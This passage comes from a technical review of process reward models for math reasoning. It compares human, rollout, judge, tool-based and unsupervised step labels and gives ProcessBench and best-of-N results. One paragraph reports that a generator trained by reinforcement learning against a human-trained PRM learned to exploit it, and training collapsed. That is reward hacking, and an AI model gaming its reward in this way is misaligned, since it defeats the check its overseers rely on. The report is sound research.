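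The Qwen team also tested its own 72-billion-parameter ORM on ProcessBench by showing it each partial solution separately. The ORM averaged 38.9, almost the same as the 40.1 of the much smaller rollout-trained PRM. On Omni-MATH the two models performed similarly. The ORM found 18.8% of the errors and accepted 50.2% of the sound solutions, compared with 12.1% and 54.4% for the PRM. On GSM8K, however, the ORM accepted under half of the sound solutions, while the PRM accepted 91.2%. The ORM still scored 68.9% at best-of-8, two points above the best result from any of the four PRMs under any scoring rule, although its size gives it an advantage.

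### Lowest scores on the final step

Zhang and colleagues see further evidence of a shift from judging steps to judging answers in where each PRM puts its lowest score. The product and minimum rules both depend heavily on the lowest step score, and the final step usually contains the answer. If a PRM's lowest score often falls on that step, the team argues, the PRM is mainly judging the answer. In the conference version of the paper, the team gives the share of solutions for which this happened:

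| PRM | Labels | Lowest score on the final step |
|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Derived from outcome labels | 54.6% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Derived from outcome labels | 52.9% |
| Math-Shepherd's released PRM | Rollout | 44.5% |
| Qwen's PRM trained on PRM800K | Human | 26.8% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollout | 17.3% |
| Qwen's PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data | Rollout | 9.8% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Rollout | 9.1% |

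The two EurusPRM models fit the argument, since their developers derived the step scores from an outcome reward model, but the rest of the table does not. The human-trained PRM put its lowest score on the final step more often than three of the four rollout-trained PRMs. Two PRMs trained on the same Math-Shepherd labels differ by 35 points, so the starting model or the training method matters more than the labels here.

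The measure is also hard to interpret. Under the convention that a step counts as wrong once any earlier step is wrong, a good PRM's scores should tend to fall through a solution, and the lowest would often be the last. A high share of lowest scores on the final step can therefore come from faithful step checking as well as from attention to the answer. A value model, by contrast, should give its highest score to the final step whenever the answer is right. The team's claim that developers turned PRMs into ORMs by optimising them for best-of-N goes beyond this evidence, because the table does not compare any PRM before and after that optimisation.

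### What the comparison controls

The judge and rollout labels cover the same 860,000 solutions, and the PRMs trained on them started from the same model and were tested on the same problems, so the difference between the two PRMs can be attributed to the labels. Replacing rollout labels with judge labels raised F1 on Omni-MATH from 19.8 to 36.1 and on OlympiadBench from 19.4 to 39.4, lowered it on GSM8K from 74.0 to 60.9, and made little difference on MATH. On the two hard subsets, Omni-MATH and OlympiadBench, the judge-trained PRM found nearly twice as many errors and accepted far more sound solutions. Finding more errors accounts for more of the gain, because F1 depends mostly on the lower of the accuracies on flawed and sound solutions. The experiment used one judge and one family of completers, so it doesn't show that any judge would do better than any completer.

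The human labels cover different problems and solutions from the judge and rollout labels, and a different model wrote the solutions. Some of these differences should have held the human-trained PRM back. It had less than a third as many samples, all from MATH problems and in the style of GPT-4, while ProcessBench's solutions come from Qwen and Llama models. It still led on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, beating the judge-trained PRM by 11.3 and 8.2 points, which is impressive. Its lead over that PRM was largest on the MATH subset, at 13.1 points, where familiar problems may have helped.

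Other differences probably favoured OpenAI's data. OpenAI selected convincing wrong solutions, and its reviewers also rated alternative steps after the same opening, which gives a model sound and unsound continuations to contrast. The Qwen team did not select its solutions this way. Research on automatic labelling suggests that such choices can matter a lot. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) found that 40,000 uncertainty-driven examples trained a better PRM than 40,000 similarity-driven ones. The uncertainty-driven set also beat automatically labelled sets of 200,000 to 500,000 examples.

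The balance of positive and negative labels may also matter. Agrawal (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argues that PRMs accept wrong steps because most step labels in their training data are positive, and that standard training on such unbalanced, noisy labels teaches them to reward fluent, locally plausible steps. Since 87% of the solutions in PRM800K's main phase have wrong answers, most of its reviews end in a negative label. The human-trained PRM may therefore have found more errors partly because it had seen proportionally more of them, regardless of who supplied the labels. Agrawal's account fits the Math-Shepherd-trained PRM, which accepted almost everything, but it doesn't explain why the PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels rejected so many sound solutions.

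Separating the effect of the labels from the effect of the solutions would require labelling PRM800K's own solutions with the judge and with rollouts, then training a PRM on each version. The Qwen team did not do this. Xie and colleagues did part of it when they compared rollout labels with the reviewers' labels on PRM800K's test set and found only 61% to 67% agreement. Since the two sources differ this much on the same steps, some of the human-trained PRM's advantage probably comes from the reviewers' judgement, but how much is unknown.

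### Replications and contrary results

Later papers often repeat the Qwen team's ranking, but few have tested it independently. In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues say that automatic step labels can lag behind those of language-model judges or people, citing the Qwen study. *Uncertainty-Based Methods* attributes the strength of the PRM trained on human labels to the quality of its data, but the Qwen team trained that PRM.

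Xie and colleagues, at another laboratory, partly replicated the Qwen team's results. Their PRM also had 7 billion parameters and learned from hard labels based on eight rollouts per step, for 128,000 solutions. On Omni-MATH it found 12.9% of the errors and accepted 54.6% of the sound solutions, close to the Qwen team's 12.1% and 54.4%. The tendency to miss errors and reject sound solutions on hard problems therefore seems reproducible, at least with Qwen models as completers. The advantage on easy problems is less certain. Xie and colleagues' PRM scored 48.7 on GSM8K, compared with 74.0 for the Qwen team's, perhaps because it had fewer training examples.

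Their best-of-8 results contradict the reversal. They trained two further PRMs on versions of the labels from which they had removed some of the errors, and accuracy at choosing solutions rose along with error finding:

| PRM | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8, 14-billion-parameter generator | Best-of-8, 3-billion-parameter generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rollout labels | 30.4 | 71.5% | 60.4% |
| Partly corrected labels | 44.3 | 74.7% | 63.2% |
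| Corrected further during training | 57.4 | 75.9% | 65.4% |

With the larger generator, choosing answers with the PRM trained on plain rollout labels was less accurate than taking the generator's single most likely answer, which was correct 72.7% of the time. Xie and colleagues trained no PRM on human labels, so their results don't show how human labels would have fared. They also ranked solutions by the average step score, a rule the Qwen team did not use. Their results do show that finding errors and choosing answers can improve together.

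The Qwen team's data has the same pattern in places. The team tried stricter definitions of a hard label, requiring more than one, then more than two, and eventually all eight rollouts to succeed before a step counted as correct. Under the strictest definition, best-of-8 accuracy fell from 65.5% to 64.4% and ProcessBench F1 fell from 40.2 to 29.5. The team's finished PRMs, which learned from rollout labels that the judge had confirmed, are also its best on both tests. The two measures seem to conflict only when the PRMs differ in what their labels mean, and then only by a point or so.

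These results all concern generators that write ordinary step-by-step solutions. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* tested PRMs with seven language models and found that the PRMs helped mathematical models of that kind but did not help reasoning models, and sometimes made their results worse. The paper also reports that 80% of the reasoning features it analysed in the Qwen team's released PRM respond to formatting, such as white space and punctuation, and not to mathematical content. If so, PRMs learn partly how sound solutions look in their training data, whatever the source of the labels.

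The ranking of judge labels below human labels is the most dated part of the comparison. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) tested reasoning models as judges on ProcessBench, where DeepSeek-R1 averaged 83.5 and QwQ-32B 83.7, against 61.2 for the judge that labelled the Qwen team's data. If a PRM trained on such a judge's verdicts scored 15 points below its judge, as the Qwen team's did, it would score about 69, well above the 56.5 from training on PRM800K's labels. This is only an extrapolation, because the gap may be larger when a PRM imitates a judge whose verdicts depend on long calculations.

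## Attempts to correct or replace rollout labels

Rollout labels need no reviewers, but they matched the judgments of PRM800K's reviewers on only about two thirds of steps. PRMs trained on them missed most errors in hard solutions and rejected much correct work. Some researchers have tried to clean the labels, and others have looked for another automatic source. A PRM trained on the resulting labels may reproduce the judgments of a larger language model, a calculation engine or its own earlier version, and only some of the experiments compare the result with human judgments.

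### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team had already labeled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge. They kept a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step or both found no error. About 40% of the solutions met this condition.

This works because the two sources tend to make different mistakes. When a problem is too hard for the completer, rollouts often label a sound step as wrong, but a judge that reads the step may accept it. A judge may also miss an error that makes all eight rollouts fail. In both cases the labels disagree, and the solution is discarded.

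Suppose the judge finds the right location in 70% of solutions, the rollouts find it in 50%, and they err independently. Both are then right in 35% of solutions and both are wrong in 15%. If their wrong locations match one time in eight, the filter keeps about 37% of the solutions, and 95% of those have the right location. If their wrong locations match half the time, the filter keeps 42.5%, and only 82% of those are right. Matching mistakes are a real risk because "no error" is one of the possible verdicts. When a solution reaches the right answer despite a subtle mistake, the rollouts often succeed and the judge often finds no error.

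Filtering kept 40% of the 860,000 solutions. The PRM trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels. The team then filtered a larger set, cutting it from 3 million samples to 1.5 million, and the gain was far bigger. A PRM trained on unfiltered rollout labels made by the same recipe had an F1 of 40.2, while the team's released PRMs, trained on filtered labels, scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

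The team did not isolate why filtering helped so much more on the larger set. That set also included solutions from newer Qwen models, so the data differed in both amount and variety.

### Why hard labels won after filtering

Luo and colleagues found that soft labels, which record the share of successful rollouts, produced a better PRM than hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between the two before filtering, but after filtering, hard labels did substantially better on both ProcessBench and best-of-8.

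The team names two disadvantages of soft labels. A step is either correct or not, so a soft label below 1 on a correct step trains the PRM to score that step too low. Eight rollouts also give only a crude estimate of the success rate. The team thinks noise in the unfiltered labels had hidden these disadvantages.

An example suggests a further reason. Suppose a sound step succeeds in three of eight rollouts, and a wrong step succeeds in one because the completer repairs it:

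| Step | Hard label | Soft label | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, three successes | 1 | 0.375 | Correct |
| Wrong, one success | 1 | 0.125 | Wrong |

Without a filter, the hard label is correct for the sound step, while the soft label is closer to correct for the wrong one. With a filter, the judge will often reject the wrong step, which removes the solution from the data. Hard labels then lose their main weakness, but soft labels still score the sound step too low. OmegaPRM had no judge to remove the repaired errors, so its preference for soft labels is compatible with the Qwen result.

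### How well the filtered models match reviewers

Zhang and colleagues trained their smaller PRM on filtered data, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model that scored 56.5 after training on PRM800K's human labels. Their PRM scored 17 points higher, mostly because it found more errors. On Omni-MATH, it found the first error in 55.2% of flawed solutions, compared with 29.8% for the PRM trained on human labels, and accepted almost as many sound solutions (83.0% against 86.3%).

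The released PRMs also beat the judge that checked their labels, whereas the PRM trained on this judge's unfiltered verdicts scored 15 points below the judge. When the judge misses an error that the rollouts catch, filtering removes the solution from the data, so the PRM does not learn that the wrong step is correct.

The published detection rates show little sign that the smaller filtered PRM was still a value model, which would miss errors mainly when the final answer was right. On MATH it found 68% of errors whether the answer was right or wrong, and on Omni-MATH it found 56% when the answer was right and about 55% when it was wrong. On OlympiadBench it found 48% when the answer was right and 58% when it was wrong, so some preference for right answers may remain. Across all 521 ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, the smaller PRM found about 56% of the errors,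 the larger one about 66%, and the PRM trained on PRM800K 33%.

These gains barely show in best-of-N results. Selecting from eight solutions with the smaller PRM gave a correct answer on 67.6% of problems, compared with 66.2% for a majority vote. When a 72-billion-parameter generator wrote the solutions, majority voting did slightly better, at 70.2% to 69.9%. The larger PRM scored twice as high on ProcessBench as the team's ORM of the same size, but their best-of-N accuracy was about equal, at 69.3% and 68.9%.

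The filtered PRMs learn to reproduce the judge's verdicts, except those the rollouts contradicted, which were removed. The team tested the PRMs against experts' marks on ProcessBench, but did not publish how often the remaining labels matched human judgments. Qwen models wrote many of ProcessBench's solutions, so the familiar style may have helped the PRMs. The larger PRM did much worse on Hard2Verify, whose solutions come from stronger models.

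### SCAN: denoising without a judge

Consensus filtering needs a judge that is already good at finding errors. Ding and colleagues instead tried to clean rollout labels using only the completer. They had compared the labels with human-marked errors and found that the labels' mistakes were related to how often the completer could solve the problem. They call this success rate the completer's self-confidence, though it is measured, not reported by the model.

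Two more findings from that comparison shaped the group's method, SCAN. When rollouts found no errors in a solution, they were wrong much less often if the completer usually solved the problem. When they detected an error on such a problem but placed it at the wrong step, that step was usually too late, most often by only a little.

One model wrote the solutions and completed the rollouts for the training data. It attempted each of 7,500 MATH training questions 64 or 128 times, which also gave its success rate on each question. For questions it usually answered correctly, the group assumed that every step was correct in solutions with the right answer and ran no rollouts on them. For solutions with wrong answers, the group ran eight rollouts from each step in order, stopping at the first step from which all eight failed.

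The labels come from a mixed rule. Let $c_t$ be the share of rollouts from step $t$ that succeed, $S$ the completer's success rate on the whole problem, and $e$ the step from which all the rollouts fail. The label is

$$\hat{y}_t = \begin{cases} \min(c_t/S,\ 1) & \text{if } e - t \le 2,\\ 1 & \text{if } e - t > 2 \text{ and } c_t > 0. \end{cases}$$

Steps well before the detected error get an ordinary hard label, and the two steps just before it get a soft one. Suppose the completer solves a problem 80% of the time and the detected error is at step 6, from which all its rollouts fail. If two of eight rollouts from step 4 succeeded and one of eight from step 5, those steps get labels of $0.25/0.8 = 0.31$ and $0.125/0.8 = 0.16$. With hard labels, both steps would be marked correct. If the real error was at step 4 and the completer sometimes repaired it, the soft labels are much closer to a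 reviewer's verdict.

Dividing by $S$ corrects for the completer's ability. A success rate of 0.4 is poor for a model that solves the problem about 80% of the time and good for one that solves it only 40% of the time. The corrected label is about 0.5 for the stronger model and 1 for the weaker one. This helps when a dataset mixes labels from several completers.

### What SCAN improved

Ding and colleagues report that their labels take 6% as much compute as ordinary rollouts. Skipping rollouts for solutions with right answers saves a lot, since a ten-step solution would otherwise need 80. Using a small completer saves more. The basic dataset of 101,000 samples used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and took 174 GPU hours. Adding 97,000 samples from two other models brought the total to 374.5 GPU hours.

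The group's main result is a rise in ProcessBench F1 from 19.9 to 59.1, but most of that rise does not measure the effect of denoising. The 19.9 is the score of the PRM's starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, when prompted to judge solutions without further training. Training the same model on PRM800K, without denoising, raises its score to 56.5.

Other tests isolate the effect of denoising better. The group compared the labels with experts' marks on ProcessBench's solutions. The share of faulty labels fell from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the completer, and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Part of this improvement probably comes from leaving out problems the completer seldom solves. In a second experiment, the group combined its labels with a judge's, as the Qwen team had done, and trained PRMs on 100,000 samples. The PRM trained without denoising scored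 52.5, and the one trained with it scored 60.8.

SCAN's best PRM scored slightly higher on average than the one trained on PRM800K's human labels. It did better on the easier GSM8K and MATH problems, tied on Omni-MATH, and did worse on OlympiadBench, where it accepted only 47.8% of sound solutions, compared with 87.3% for the human-trained PRM. A lack of harder training problems can't be the whole explanation, because PRM800K also contains only MATH problems. SCAN's soft labels still depend on the completer's chance of reaching the correct answer, which may have led the PRM to score sound work on hard problems too low.

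The group also sorted 60 ProcessBench errors by type. SCAN's PRM was accurate on 15 of 20 calculation errors, but on only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. The sample is small, but the difference is consistent with the method, since a false calculation usually leads to a wrong answer and an unjustified inference may not.

SCAN's labels reflect the completer's ability to reach the answer in the key, adjusted for the completer's strength. A model trained on them cannot learn to flag a faulty step in a solution with the right answer, because SCAN labels every step of that solution correct. For example, Tyrion's nonsensical second line would enter the training data as correct. The group acknowledges this limit and suggests that large judge models could supply the missing step-level judgments.

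### Noise-aware learning

Xie and colleagues addressed the two kinds of mistake separately. Hard rollout labels had matched PRM800K's human labels on at most 67% of steps, regardless of which model completed the solutions, and running more rollouts did not eliminate the disagreement.

To catch repaired errors, the group had a small judge model read each successful rollout. If a later step corrected the step under review, the group counted that rollout as a failure. Suppose two of eight rollouts reach the right answer, but only after correcting the step's false claim that 481 is prime. The ordinary hard label would be 1, but counting both rollouts as failures leaves no successes, so the label becomes 0.

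The correction improved the labels for every completer, but many still differed from the reviewers' labels. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, agreement with the reviewers ranged from 67% to 69%. The largest gain came from using a 14-billion-parameter judge on rollouts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which raised agreement from 61% to 71%. The correction can only turn successes into failures, so it cannot fix the label of a sound step when every rollout from that step failed.

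For those steps, the group relied on a PRM trained on the corrected labels. It scored the training steps with this PRM, replaced each label that differed from the PRM's score by more than a threshold with that score, and then trained again. The threshold was 0.3 in the first round, 0.2 in the second and 0.1 in the third. For example, a sound step labeled 0 that the PRM scores 0.8 gets the new label 0.8, while a step labeled 1 that the PRM scores 0.95 keeps its label.

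Relabelling can fix isolated mistakes, but probably not those that the label source makes consistently, because the PRM learns them too. The group argues that few wrong labels remain by this stage, so a strong disagreement between the PRM and a label usually means the label is wrong. But in its own check, about 31% of the corrected labels from its training set-up still differed from those of PRM800K's reviewers. The solutions used in training may have been easier to label, but the check gives little support for the assumption that few wrong labels remain.

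The two published examples show the intended effect. The PRM trained on plain rollout labels gave 0.89 to the false claim that 481 is prime. The score fell to 0.43 after the judge's correction and to 0.36 after relabelling. The score for the valid conversion of $212_3$ to 23 rose from 0.40 to 0.91 after the judge's correction, then fell to 0.89 after relabelling. The judge's correction accounted for most of the change in both examples.

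Together, the two corrections raised average ProcessBench F1 from 30.4 to 57.4. The next table compares the mistakes of the corrected PRMs on Omni-MATH, the hardest subset. All five started from 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics models.

| PRM | Omni-MATH: errors found | Omni-MATH: sound solutions accepted | Average F1, all four subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |
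| Plain rollout labels (Xie and colleagues) | 12.9% | 54.6% | 30.4 |
| Noise-aware learning | 32.9% | 61.9% | 57.4 |
| SCAN, larger dataset | 37.8% | 53.1% | 59.1 |
| Consensus filtering (Qwen) | 55.2% | 83.0% | 73.5 |

Noise-aware learning and SCAN found more errors than the human-trained PRM, but they rejected about 40% to 50% of the sound solutions. A person relying on either to check hard problems would have to review many sound solutions again. Consensus filtering largely avoided this, probably because its large judge seldom rejects sound steps. That judge accepted 90.9% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions.

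Noise-aware learning starts with labels derived from a completer and an answer key, corrects them with a small judge, and then trains the PRM partly on its own predictions. Unlike the Qwen team, Xie and colleagues compared their labels with human ones. They did so only before relabelling, so it is not known whether the final labels were closer to a reviewer's verdicts.

### Tools, probabilities and self-training

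A calculation engine can check some steps without relying on a language model's judgment. In *GroundedPRM*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) translated steps into queries for Wolfram Alpha, a program that solves equations and evaluates expressions. They still used rollouts, organised as a search tree, and scored each one by combining the tool's checks of its steps with the correctness of its final answer. Trained on about 40,000 samples, their PRM scored 39.7 on ProcessBench, compared with 31.5 for Math-Shepherd's released PRM. Their main comparison leaves out the Qwen team's filtered PRMs. With 10,000 samples, training on the tool-checked labels gave a score of 35.0, compared with 25.9 for PRM800K's labels. With 40,000 samples, the scores were 39.7 and 39.0, so the advantage might vanish with more data.

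The tool's verdicts alone gave 35.0. The group explains that the tool catches surface arithmetic errors but often misses deeper logical flaws. The group also removed examples that the tool could not check, so the remaining data probably contains fewer arguments that don't reduce to a calculation. The resulting PRM is trained to reproduce the tool's verdicts on calculations and the answer key's verdict on the outcome. The experiment compares this PRM with one trained on human labels, but it doesn't compare the two sets of labels.

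*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* avoids almost all text generation by measuring how a step changes a language model's expectation of the answer. The method takes the correct answer $A$ and four wrong ones, $\tilde{A}_1$ to $\tilde{A}_4$. For a question $q$ and a step $s_i$, the reward is

$$r_i = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}.$$

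If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves the probability of each wrong one, the reward is $\log 2 + \log 2 \approx 1.39$. Steps that leave these probabilities about the same get a reward near 0, and the method then rescales the rewards into soft labels. On a sample of 10,000 solutions, this took 16% of the time of rollouts and generated 2% as many tokens. When both methods labeled the same 80,000 solutions, the PRM trained on these labels scored 34.6 on ProcessBench, against 27.7 for one trained on rollout labels. Running rollouts for the first step only, where the probabilities are noisiest, raised the score to 36.8 and the time to 30% of that of full rollouts. The group chose the score threshold that gave the best F1 on each dataset, so these scores are somewhat inflated.

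The contrastive reward is based on a language model's prediction of where a solution is heading, and computing it requires the correct answer. It is therefore closer to a change in value than to a reviewer's judgment. Tyrion's nonsensical line could receive a high reward by making "12" more likely, while a true but redundant step would receive little. The experiments compare the method with other automatic labels on benchmarks but do not include a PRM trained on human labels.

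*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses neither step labels nor the answer key. Given a proposed first error, the method inserts a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the error, then uses a language model to compute the probability of those signs. It scores several solutions together, so that each marked solution serves as an example for the next, and trains a PRM to propose the error positions with the highest joint score. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct supplies the probabilities and is also the PRM's starting point.

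The unsupervised PRM averaged about 48.4 over ProcessBench's four subsets, compared with 37.2 for the same model judging each solution separately. The group trained it on the solutions in PRM800K without their labels, and trained a second PRM on the same solutions with the labels. The two were nearly equal at choosing among eight solutions, averaging 60.1% and 60.0%. The unsupervised PRM worked better as a reward for reinforcement learning. When the human-trained PRM was the only reward, training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics generator collapsed within 50 iterations because the generator learned to exploit the PRM. With the unsupervised PRM, training finished, and the generator reached 82.9% on the MATH test, compared with 80.1% when the reward came from checking final answers.

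The group does not yet know why its PRM was harder to exploit. The PRM's labels come from the language model's own judgement, so the PRM should also miss any error the model consistently overlooks. The comparison with human labels covers answer choice and reinforcement learning, neither of which directly measures agreement with a reviewer. The main comparison on ProcessBench is only with the judge.

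### PRMs that write out a check

Another approach changes the PRM rather than the labels, so that it writes an analysis of a step before giving its verdict. She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, provide the clearest test of what this adds, because they used human labels. They prompted Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write four analyses of each step in PRM800K and kept only those whose verdict matched the reviewer's. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write such analyses, and afterwards to prefer those that ended in the reviewer's verdict. At test time the model wrote ten analyses of each step, and the step's score was the average probability the model gave to "correct" across them.

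The analysing model scored 70.4 on ProcessBench. A PRM that gives only a score, trained from the same starting model on the same human labels, scored 56.5. (The paper prints 58.5, but its results on the four subsets average 56.5.) On PRMBench, the analysing model scored 66.8 and the score-only PRM scored 58.3. The gain comes from writing the analyses, learning from a larger model's text and averaging ten attempts, which this comparison does not separate. A separate test on GroundedPRM, which also writes a justification, suggests that writing helps on its own, because its ProcessBench score fell from 39.7 to 28.8 when it gave verdicts without one.

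Writing out a check also made the PRM stricter. On Omni-MATH, the model that wrote analyses found 55.5% of the errors and accepted 65.6% of the sound solutions, while the score-only PRM found 29.8% and accepted 86%. Before the preference training, the model that wrote analyses found 40.1% of the errors and accepted 75.5% of the sound solutions. A reviewer using the final model to look for mistakes would find many more of them, but would also have to dismiss many more false alarms.

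R-PRM copies the verdicts of OpenAI's reviewers, and a language model writes the explanations. Keeping only analyses with the right verdict does not guarantee that their reasoning is right, because an analysis can correctly call a step wrong but give the wrong reason. Both main tests in She and colleagues' paper use step labels rather than final answers, and ProcessBench's labels come directly from human experts, so the results are better evidence of fidelity to human review than a best-of-N result would be.

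GenPRM also writes out its reasoning, and adds checks that run as code. Ding and colleagues group it with methods that use a large judge to clean rollout labels, so it mainly reproduces a larger model's judgement rather than a human reviewer's. Its high ProcessBench score shows that it often finds the errors experts find, but the score doesn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of combining several written checks at test time.

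The disadvantage is the extra compute. A score-only PRM reads a solution once, while R-PRM writes ten analyses for every step, or 100 for a ten-step solution. In tests by Ding and colleagues on four GPUs, their score-only PRMs processed 44 samples a second, while a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that wrote long checks processed one every two seconds. The slower model was also less accurate, with a ProcessBench F1 of 53.4 against 59.1 for the best score-only PRM, so longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better judgement.

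If each of the 930,000 solutions in OpenAI's test counted as one sample, the score-only PRM would need about six hours at those speeds, and the reasoning model about three weeks. People would need 77,500 hours, about 150 times as long as the reasoning model's written check. A modest gain in fidelity could justify the reasoning model's extra time when the task is to check finished work.

Training a generator is more demanding. One pass through the training problems with DeepMind's step-by-step method could require about ten million verdicts, or 100 million written analyses at ten per verdict. A developer could generate fewer analyses per verdict, but She and colleagues report that accuracy rises with the number, so this would lose some of the fidelity gained from the written checks.
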